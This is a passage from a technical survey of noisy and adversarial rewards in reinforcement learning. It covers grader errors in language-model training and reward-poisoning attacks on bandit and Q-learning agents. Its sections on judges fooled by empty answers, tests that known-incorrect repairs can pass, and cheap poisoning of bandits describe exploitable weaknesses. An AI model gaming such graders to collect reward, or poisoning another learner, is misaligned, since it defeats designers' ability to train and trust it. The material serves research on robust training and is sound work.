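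Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a probability for each stage instead of trusting every detection. Their method also learns the reward machine from the noisy detections. In their tests, it performed about as well as methods given a handmade one.

An agent that keeps probabilities can still make errors if it treats repeated guesses as independent. In one task from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a mining robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it thinks a cell has a 30 percent chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent, it puts its chance of having found gold at 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, after two digs and 83 percent after five. The true probability is still 30 percent, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In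 the experiments, the robot learned to dig in the same spot repeatedly before it left for the depot.

Li and colleagues saw the same mistake in a simulated cleaning task. Before the agent enters the kitchen, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already. An agent that treats each time step as a new one-in-three chance estimates, after ten steps, a 98 percent probability that any given chore is done. It wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores.

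A cruder method treats the most probable guess as a fact. It failed in a driving task where the car's forward-facing camera can't see the traffic light when the car reverses into the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the agent always concluded that it hadn't run a red light and learned to reverse through the junction. The same method succeeded in the kitchen task, partly by luck. Each chore was probably not done, so the agent assumed that none were done and went in to check.

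Li and colleagues' best method trains a network to predict the current stage from the agent's whole history, so the network can learn which guesses are linked. An agent using it performed almost as well as one that always knew the true events. However, the network needs examples labelled with the correct stage, and these may be scarce when some events are very rare.

In both papers, the rewards are correct during training, and only the agent's knowledge of events is noisy. Li and colleagues' agents still learned bad habits. If designers used the same detectors to calculate the reward, detection mistakes would also become reward errors. An agent that went to the office after a false coffee detection would then be rewarded for delivering an empty cup.

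### The robot in the shower

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower. While it is there, the sensor reports the maximum reward of 1 on every step, whatever the true reward is. Unlike a noisy sensor's readings, these don't scatter, so an average over a thousand steps is also 1.

More data from the shower doesn't help because both explanations predict the same data. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the sensor has shorted and the shower is worth 0, and a 90 percent chance that the sensor works and the shower is worth 1. It expects to read 1 every time in either case, so after a million readings of 1 it still thinks the chance of a short circuit is 10 percent.

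This is also why the robot can't correct the mistake by acting on it, as it could with the overrated actions. When the robot repeats an action that had a lucky reading, it gets a lower reward, but the reward for the shower stays high every time. Trying something else doesn't help either, because if the robot bakes cakes and gets a lower reward, it can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the cake reading is wrong.

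Everitt and colleagues say the difficulty arises because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot can therefore judge the shower only when its sensor is wet. They propose letting the robot learn about the shower while it is somewhere else. For example, a person who occasionally evaluates situations carefully could give the robot an evaluation of the shower while it is in the hallway, where its sensor is dry.

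The robot doesn't need to know which rooms are safe, as long as it knows how many could be faulty. Suppose at most q rooms corrupt the reports received there. If the robot hears about the shower in more than 2q rooms, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority must be right. With one faulty room, reports from three rooms are enough. If the designers can guarantee that a particular room is safe, a single report received there is enough.

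The vote works because a sensor fault depends on where the robot is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. The vote would not correct a person who wrongly believes that the robot should stand in the shower, because that person would give the same bad advice in every room.

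## Task-specific noise from human teachers and automated graders

To deal with mistakes by human teachers and automated graders, designers need to know how often a grader is wrong and whether it more often rewards bad work or rejects good work. Which mistake is more common depends largely on what the grader compares the work with. An answer checker compares answers with a particular form of the right answer, so it tends to reject correct answers written differently. Test suites tend to accept wrong programs because they check for signs of errors and can miss them. People and judging models can err either way.

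### How teachers differ

Suppose a language model writes essays, and the designers want to reward any essay that deserves at least 6 points out of 10. A strict teacher who requires 7 points wrongly rejects every essay that deserves between 6 and 7, while a lenient teacher who requires only 5 wrongly accepts every essay that deserves between 5 and 6. Both teachers' errors depend on the response, because they misjudge only essays close to the 6-point threshold.

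Inattention spreads errors evenly across essays. A teacher who skips one essay in ten and tosses a coin to grade it has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of 5 percent each. A teacher who lacks expertise makes most mistakes on hard questions and in favour of answers that look right, because someone who can't follow a proof has to judge it by its layout and confident tone.

People also make mistakes on tasks with a definite answer. PRM800K is a large dataset of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. About 20 percent of its labels are wrong, according to *DeepSeekMath*, which Gupta and Joshi cite.

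### From comparisons to a reward model

People are too slow to grade every answer a language model writes during training. Designers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments first and train a reward model to imitate them. Typically, an annotator reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

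P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 90 percent of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. In reinforcement learning, the score of each new answer then serves as its observed reward.

Random slips shrink the differences between scores but don't reverse them. If each annotator presses the wrong key one time in ten, 82 percent of the recorded choices favour A instead of 90, and the score difference falls to about 1.5. A habit that annotators share does more harm. If they tend to pick the longer answer regardless of its content, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even among answers that nobody has compared.

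*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reactions to single answers, such as likes and clicks, because users of a finished product seldom compare two answers. It gives each answer its own false-positive and false-negative rate, instead of one pair of rates for the whole dataset. In its analysis, the expected training loss is the loss on the correct labels plus, for each answer, the noise rate times the difference between the loss on the wrong label and the loss on the right one. Where the noise rate is high, the wrong label has more influence than the right one, so the reward model learns the mistake.

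### When disagreement is an error

A common way to check human judgments is to give the same item to two people. If there is one right verdict and each person independently misses it with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Two people who are each wrong 10 percent of the time therefore agree 82 percent of the time.

Raw agreement can mislead when most items get the same verdict. Two annotators who each accept 90 percent of answers at random, without reading them, agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two annotators who each accept 90 percent of answers and agree on 91 percent of them have a kappa of only 0.5.

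Agreement can be very high when annotators have an answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had two people independently judge whether 1,000 responses matched the reference answers. The responses came from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset, 200 from each. GPT-4o, a language model, judged the same responses under the same instructions. The average kappa between person and model was 0.93, and it was at least 0.91 on every dataset. The annotators were only two classmates, and the study compares them with the model, not with each other. But since both agreed so closely with the same model, they can't have disagreed with each other very often.

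Many requests have no answer key. Pan and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 a.m., and one of the two replies changes the time to 2 p.m. Annotators are likely to agree, and anyone who prefers the 2 p.m. reply has made a mistake. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy and reassurance. Both are appropriate, and annotators who value emotional support may prefer the sympathetic one.

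Pan and colleagues still assume that there is one true preference in the second case and treat departures from it as noise. But they also acknowledge that neither quality always matters more, so it is hard to see why either choice should count as the true preference.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the practical reply and 40 percent prefer the sympathetic one. The reward model fits a reward difference of about 0.4 in favour of the practical reply. It would fit the same difference if everyone wanted practical help but pressed the wrong key 40 percent of the time. If the disagreement comes from slips, designers need more annotators or more careful ones. If it comes from a difference in values, the true reward isn't defined until designers decide whose preferences the model should serve. They could adopt the majority's preference or let the reward depend on what each user wants.

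Designers can often tell these causes apart by asking the same annotators again. If an annotator reverses a verdict a week later, at least one of the two verdicts was unreliable. If everyone repeats their verdict and the group still splits 60 to 40, adding annotators will only measure the split more precisely. Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining clean labels through expert audits or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation should work for the rescheduling request, but in the other case it only shows which taste is more common.

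### Answer checkers

A rule-based answer checker rejects a correct answer whenever it takes a form the rules don't cover, such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3, and programmers can't anticipate every form. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a checker rejects 45° when the key gives the angle as π/4. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the key or the program has a fault.

Studies of checkers usually report precision and recall. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so it equals 1 − ρ1. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Huang and colleagues measured both for three widely used checkers on answers from one strong open model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Two of the checkers can interpret LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics.

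| Checker | Method | Average recall, four mathematics datasets | Lowest recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | Mostly text matching | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Interprets LaTeX | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| HuggingFace | Interprets LaTeX | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in general science. The average false-negative rate was 7 to 14 percent in mathematics and 42 to 65 percent in general science, where answers are more varied and less structured. GPT-4o also makes some mistakes, so differences of a point or two between checkers mean little.

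The rules had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve the most complex questions, and that the rules often misjudge answers to these questions. Checkers may therefore need to improve as models do.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of a rule-based checker's rejections were mistaken. They had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and kept 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required format but failed the checker. Two other language models then re-examined these responses. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models judged the response correct, which happened for 87,000 responses, or 38.5 percent. They checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found only one that was wrong. The hand check doesn't show how many mistaken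 rejections the two models missed, so the true share may be higher.

Cai and colleagues take their 38 percent figure from this study. It is the share of rejected responses that were correct, so we can't compare it directly with Huang and colleagues' 7 to 14 percent. The model wrote about a million responses. If nearly all were in the required format and the accepted ones were correct, the checker accepted about 774,000 correct answers and rejected 87,000. That gives a ρ1 of about 10 percent, within the range that Huang and colleagues found.

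The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the key. Formatting, such as a missing space, was second, and notation, such as an interval in the key and an inequality in the response, was third. The share of mistaken rejections varied with the source of the problems, and Xu and colleagues found that it was above half for one source.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoided the need for a second judge by rewriting answers in ways that are certain to preserve their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is a proven false negative. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four widely used verifiers. On identical inputs, the least tolerant verifier accepted 53.8 percent and the most tolerant 95.2 percent. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9 percent of pairs. In one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused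 93 percent of the failures on forms that the checker was supposed to handle.

A model in training may write some of these forms often and others never, so Xin's percentages aren't estimates of ρ1 during training. But the disagreement within one library means that designers can change the false-negative rate a great deal just by changing its settings.

Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A checker may also accept a correct final answer that follows from faulty reasoning, which is a false positive if the designers meant to reward the reasoning rather than just the answer.

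### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass, although it is wrong about 1900. If the tests themselves are correct, a correct program passes however it is written, so test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect programs.

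More random tests catch more bugs but can still miss rare ones. If a bug affects 10 percent of inputs, a program has a 73 percent chance of passing three random tests and a 4 percent chance of passing thirty. The leap-year bug affects only 3 years in 400, so thirty random years would miss it about 80 percent of the time. A programmer who knows the rule about centuries would catch it with one well-chosen test.

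Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of such gaps. In one, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number. Models' measured success fell by up to 19.3–28.9 percent with the new tests.

Stricter tests aren't always more accurate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, another set of programming problems. The original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. When someone inspected these apparent false positives, only about half were wrong programs. The extended tests had rejected the rest by mistake.

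In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real faults in software projects, and tests check whether the repairs work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tasks whose tests a bad repair could pass. An attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5 percent with repeated attempts. These figures are the share of tasks where the attacker found a gap in the tests. The false-positive rate for the repairs that models ordinarily write could be much lower, because most wrong repairs aren't designed to exploit such gaps.

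Defective tests can also make the opposite error and reject correct programs, for example by requiring a particular error message that the task never mentions. Rajan also examined tests that language models had written to close the gaps in the original tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9 percent of these new tests were defective and rejected even the reference repair. Replacing the original tests with them would have reduced false positives but added false negatives.

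Even formal proofs can be graded wrongly. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small core program that certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of formally stated problems and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, so a proof of them earns a reward without solving the intended problem, and others were impossible to prove, so no solution could earn a reward.

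### Judging models

A judging model reads the response, usually with the reference answer, and gives a verdict. It can match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4, so it can avoid many of a rule-based checker's false negatives. But its verdict can depend on wording unrelated to correctness.

The judge with 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives comes from Cai and colleagues, who counted 168 and 81 such mistakes on 500 answers from the MATH-500 set. These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, not ρ0 and ρ1, so subtracting both from 1 gives the share of correct verdicts, 0.50, not Youden's J. If half of the answers were correct, ρ0 was 67 percent, ρ1 was 32 percent and J was about 0. No split of the 500 answers gives a J above 0.04, so the judge did hardly better than random guessing.

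The same caution applies to the rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested on the same set, which had 10.4 percent false negatives. If half of the answers were correct, its ρ1 was 21 percent and its J was 0.79 rather than 0.90, though the checker was still far better than the judge.

Other judges do much better on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues tested six general-purpose models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, as judges of the strong model's mathematics answers. The judges' precision ranged from 0.94 to just under 1, but one of the smallest rejected 22 to 28 percent of correct answers, depending on the dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models can overthink simple cases.

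In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) found a stronger tendency to reject. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers in their tests but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, though, and may have been easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes.

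Judges can also accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues tested 16 judges with empty, meaningless and formulaic answers to 471 problems. Acceptance rates for the six kinds of answer they highlight ranged from 0 to 77.9 percent. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 44.4 percent of the empty answers, while a general model with 72 billion accepted 0.4 percent. Size isn't the only factor, since the mathematics version of the larger model accepted 18.9 percent.

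Two judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were the most resistant. They accepted at most 1.1 percent of any of the six kinds. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to influence the verdict, and that training on yes-or-no decisions teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also tested judges with empty and formulaic answers. Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates from this study of 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for o1. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted no more than 1.3 percent of any of the six kinds of answer. Neither figure for Qwen2.5-72B is therefore a fixed property of the model. Differences in the test answers or in the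 instructions to the judge could explain the gap.

Designers can also combine a rule-based checker with a judge that reconsiders only the answers the checker rejects. This produces fewer false negatives than the checker alone but can produce more false positives. On the hardest of Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets, adding a small judge to the HuggingFace checker raised recall from 0.88 to 0.92 and lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.95.

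In open-ended work, a judge may grade a response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether medical advice mentions a particular risk. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak judge had rates of 10.3 percent false positives and 6.8 percent false negatives on medical rubrics, and 19.8 percent and 4.4 percent on science rubrics. The panel may also be wrong when all its members make the same mistake.

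Judges differ most on disputed criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items and found balanced accuracies from 55.65 to 84.81 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of 1 − ρ0 and 1 − ρ1, so Youden's J ranged from 0.11 to 0.70.

### Wrong reference answers

A grader can follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the answer key lists 14 but the correct answer is 12. The grader then rejects every correct answer and accepts 14, which the model is quite likely to give if the person who wrote the key made a common mistake.

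Such errors can be frequent. Gupta and Joshi, citing Liu, Xia and colleagues, report that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. They also cite *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62 percent of a sample of problems that ask for a database query.

Zhu and Kang also found incomplete answer keys by accident. They needed wrong labels for an experiment and took them from model answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4 percent of these answers were correct. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

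Designers can look for wrong answer keys by having several strong models answer each question. If the models agree with one another but not with the key, a person should check that question. This will miss some errors, because the models can make the same mistake as the key.

### The same error rate on easy and hard questions

Even if a grader's error rates never change, its rewards become less trustworthy as questions get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones, so ρ0 is 2 percent and ρ1 is 0. The table gives the average result for 10,000 answers.

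| Share of answers that are correct | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |

Youden's J is 0.98 in every row, so a nearly perfect J doesn't guarantee that most rewards go to correct answers. If the model answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 7.7 percent chance of containing at least one correct answer. If the grader's errors are independent, the group has a 14.8 percent chance of containing at least one wrong answer that the grader rewards.

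Huang and colleagues found that a judge with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 0.98 over all the strong model's answers on one mathematics dataset. Its precision fell to 0.58 when they tested it only on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, of which roughly 7 percent were correct. Yet the figures imply that it accepted only about 3 percent of the wrong answers in that group.

For the same reason, we can't conclude from a checker's precision of 0.99 that ρ0 is 1 percent. If 80 percent of answers are correct and recall is 0.93, a checker with this precision accepts nearly 4 percent of wrong answers. On harder questions, of which the model answers only 10 percent correctly, the same checker's precision falls to 0.73.

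In practice, the error rates can also change with problem difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier that works without a reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, it rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter. A model trained with a verifier like this would be rewarded for only about half of its correct responses to the hardest problems.

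## Adversarial noise

Reward noise is adversarial when someone chooses which rewards to alter in order to change what the agent learns. Researchers call this reward poisoning. A dirty lens and an intruder may each corrupt 500 of the cleaning robot's rewards, but the lens corrupts them wherever the robot is, while the intruder can pick the 500 that most affect what it learns. The number of wrong rewards is therefore a poor measure of the damage. The fake ball in Pong is not reward poisoning because it did not change the rewards.

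### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, knows and wants. The attacker may be able to change every reward or only some. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) also considers an attacker who changes which states actions lead to, for example by manipulating the demand that an inventory-management program faces.

Studies differ most in what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's Q-values at every step. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the environment but not the algorithm. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022), the attacker knows neither. Those attacks altered rewards in only a small fraction of training steps in simulated control tasks, yet agents trained with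 several standard algorithms learned poor policies.

An attacker's budget can limit the total size of the changes, the size of each change or the number of rewards changed. Changing 1,000 rewards by 0.01 each and changing ten rewards by 1 each both add up to 10, but a limit of 0.1 per reward rules out only the larger changes.

An attacker can see all the data and plan every change in advance if the agent learns from a fixed data set. If the agent instead collects data as it learns, the attacker has to choose each change as the data arrives, but early changes also influence what the agent tries later.

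An attacker may want the learner to perform worse in general or to learn a particular policy. For example, a rival may only want an advertising system to earn less, while an advertiser wants it to show his own advertisement.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning task with only one state. In each round, the agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose there are two arms, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each arm a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm. It then chooses the arm with the higher score. The bonus makes it return to arms it has rarely tried.

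*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees which arm the agent pulled and the reward it produced, and can change the reward before the agent receives it. If the attacker subtracts 0.2 from every reward from the better arm, that arm's average reward appears to be 0.4. The agent then returns to it only while the exploration bonus makes up for the apparent gap of 0.1, which is until it has pulled the arm about 200 ln t times by round t.

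In a million rounds, the agent therefore pulls the better arm at most about 2,800 times. The attacker changes less than 0.3 percent of the payments, by a total of about 550, and the agent loses almost 100,000 in true reward. If the game lasts a thousand times as long, ln t rises only from 13.8 to 20.7, so the total alteration rises by half, to about 830.

The cost grows so slowly because the attacker pays only when the agent makes what now looks like a mistake, and a good learner makes fewer and fewer of those. Jun and colleagues prove that the same holds for any algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically without an attack. Other ways of altering the payments are much more expensive, as estimates for a million rounds show:

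| Change to each payment | Arm the agent settles on | Total alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Better arm lowered by 0.2 | Worse | At most about 550 |
| Better arm lowered by 0.05 | Better | About 50,000 |
| Worse arm raised by 0.2 | Worse | About 200,000 |

Lowering the better arm's reward by 0.05 fails because that arm still appears to give a higher reward than the worse one, so the agent keeps pulling it and the attacker has to keep altering the reward. Raising the worse arm's reward does get the agent to choose that arm, but the attacker must then alter the reward every time the agent pulls it.

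The average noise rate is tiny only because the agent avoids the better arm, where every reward is wrong. If the adversary instead spread the same total reduction of 550 evenly over all million rounds, each reward would fall by 0.00055, and the agent would still find the better arm.

So far the attacker has known each arm's average reward. Jun and colleagues show that an attacker without this knowledge can estimate the averages during the attack and push the other arm's running average below the target arm's, with a safety margin that shrinks as the attacker sees more rewards. In one simulation, the arms' average rewards differed by 0.1 and the agent explored at random with a probability that fell over time. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent pulled the worse arm 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it.

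These results assume that the attacker can lower a reward by any amount, and his largest changes tend to come early. Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 limit the changes he can make, but he could still make the better arm appear to average 0.4 by changing a third of its 1s to 0s at random, provided he knew the averages. He would also have to alter the rewards more if the agent never stopped exploring. If it picked an arm at random in one round out of ten, it would pull the better arm about 50,000 times in a million rounds, and he would have to alter the rewards by a total of about 10,000.

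Attacks on UCB can succeed with even less total change to the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack in which this total grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves a nearly matching lower bound.

### Poisoning a fixed data set

The bandit attack needed little tampering because the agent learned to avoid the poisoned action. An agent that learns from a fixed data set can't avoid it, so the attacker has to alter enough records to move the averages. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, assume that the attacker sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm and can change any reward by any amount. The agent estimates rewards and transitions from the data and then computes the best policy. If there are finitely many states and actions and each combination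 appears in the data, the attacker can make the agent learn any policy.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent in one of two states can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, and the data contain one record of each choice in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. The attacker wants the agent always to move, with a Q-value for moving that is 1 higher than for staying. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes to the rewards, staying ends up with a reward of 0 and moving with a reward of 1. Each of the four recorded rewards changes by 1, for a total of 4. With a hundred copies of each record, the total would be 400.

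For general tasks, Ma and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient total change lies between

½(1 − γ) × Δ × m and ½(1 + γ) × Δ × T,

where T is the number of records and m is the number for the rarest combination of state and action. Δ is the largest amount by which a Q-value of the attacker's policy falls short of the best alternative, plus his margin. The upper limit grows with the size of the data set, but the lower one depends on m, which doesn't have to grow with it. A large data set may therefore give little protection to a situation that it covers with only a few records.

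### Poisoning an agent while it learns

A limit on the size of each reward change can make an attack on a Q-learning agent impossible. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, he can shift a Q-value in the long run by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this is 10Δ. He can lower the best action's Q-value and raise another action's by up to 10Δ each, so he can't reverse a gap larger than 20Δ.

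The cleaning robot's Q-values in the hallway are 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying, a gap of 0.9, and the gap in the kitchen is the same. If the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.045, the robot eventually learns the best policy even if every reward is altered. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a size above which an attack is certain to be possible, which is 0.855 for an attacker who wants to keep the robot in the hallway. A simple attack already works above 0.45, by adding the full amount whenever the robot stays in the hallway and subtracting it from every other reward.

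Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Larger gaps help only if the attacker's limit stays fixed. If the attacker can change a reward by half its range, multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't help, because the limit also grows tenfold.

They also explain why it helps an attacker to read the Q-values. If he ignores what the agent has learned, he may have to wait for random exploration to take it everywhere, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. If he follows its progress, he can steer it to one target state, change its policy there and move on to the next without undoing his earlier changes. In tasks such as grid worlds, the number of steps then grows only polynomially. But he can target only a few states, roughly the logarithm of the total number, and must be free to change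 the rewards as much as he needs.

Rakhsha and colleagues extend the idea behind the bandit attack to tasks with many states. Their attacker lowers the rewards for departing from a target policy and leaves the rewards for following it unchanged. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps on which it departs from the target policy shrinks towards zero, as does the average amount by which the attacker changes the reward per step. They assume that the agent maximises its average reward without discounting, and that it would keep returning to every state under any policy.

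In their simulations, the attack that required the smallest changes to rewards depended on whether the attacker acted before or during learning. Before learning, he could make much smaller changes overall by also raising the rewards for the policy he wanted the agent to follow. During learning, he had to keep adding those increases because the agent kept following that policy.

In some tasks, an attacker can't succeed with only a little tampering because of how the agent represents the task. Suppose a thermostat has a low, a medium and a high setting, and the agent assumes that reward changes in a straight line from low to high. An attacker can make low or high look best, but not medium, because a straight line can't peak in the middle. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test based on this idea for tasks whose rewards and transitions are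 linear in a set of features. The test checks whether any allowed set of rewards makes the attacker's policy strictly best in every state that policy visits, without changing the rewards for following it. If so, the attacker can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than time. Otherwise, the total must grow in proportion to time, even against an ordinary algorithm with no defences.

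The protection depends on the representation. If the agent keeps a separate average for each thermostat setting, the attacker can make medium look best, as he did with the slot machines. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested their criterion on standard tasks with learned linear representations. The tasks it classed as vulnerable were much easier to poison, but they caution that the guarantee may not carry over from the representation to the original task.

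### Learners that limit the damage

Designers can also make the learning algorithm more robust. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures an attack by its total corruption C. In each round, the attacker chooses how much to change each arm's reward, and C is the sum of the largest change from each round. The attacker knows the probability that the agent will pull each arm, but must choose the changes before the agent picks an arm.

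This rule doesn't protect UCB, because UCB involves no randomness. An attacker who knows the algorithm can predict when it will pull the better arm and alter only those rewards, as before. If the agent chooses its arm at random, the attacker has to prepare a change for every round in which the agent might pull the better arm, and all of these changes count toward C.

Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of a learner and picks one of them at random in each round. The fast copies decide quickly but are easy to fool. A slow copy takes part so rarely that it meets little of the corruption. If C is 1,000 and a copy acts in one round out of 1,000, it meets a corruption of 1 on average. When a slow copy rejects an arm, the faster copies must drop it too. The expected regret is at most a constant times

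log(KT) × the sum over worse arms of (K × C + log T) / gap,

where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds and the gap is how much less an arm pays than the best one. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues calculate regret from the altered payments, but this differs from regret in true payments by at most 2C.

For the two slot machines, suppose the unknown constant is 1. With a million rounds and a corruption of 550, the bound is about 160,000, which is useless because always pulling the worse arm loses only 100,000. With a billion rounds and a corruption of 830, the bound is about 360,000, while always pulling the worse arm loses 100 million. The guarantee is useful only when the game is long compared with the corruption.

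Lykouris and colleagues also prove that some linear growth with C is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps logarithmic regret when nobody interferes. Later work has therefore tried to reduce the factor that multiplies C. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removes the division by the gap from the corruption term. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the resulting bound is K × C plus the sum of 1/gap, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the two slot machines, each unit of corruption then adds a tenth as much to the bound.

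In tasks with many states, an early bound on regret grew with C√T + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes and T is the total number of episodes. With a thousand corrupted episodes in a million, this expression equals two million. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound that only adds a corruption term to the usual regret. The bound applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and covers corrupted transitions as well as rewards.

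*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) assumes that the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt before learning starts, and that the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice. The regret grows with the square root of T × C, where T is the number of rounds and C is the amount of corruption, so a small amount of corruption increases regret more than it would under an additive bound.

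*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lets the adversary see the agent's action before altering the reward, and lets the true rewards change over time. Randomising can then become a weakness, because many randomised algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of the action so that rare actions count fully. If the agent had a 1 percent chance of choosing an action, changing that action's reward by 0.2 changes the estimate by 20. The paper's algorithm still achieves a corruption term of d × C, where d is the number of features, which matches the known lower bound.

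None of these guarantees helps much against an attacker who can alter a fixed share of all rewards. If the attacker changes 10 percent of the slot machines' payments by 1 each, C is a tenth of the number of rounds. A bound proportional to C then allows the agent to lose 0.1 per round, as much as it would lose by always pulling the worse arm.

### Poisoned preferences

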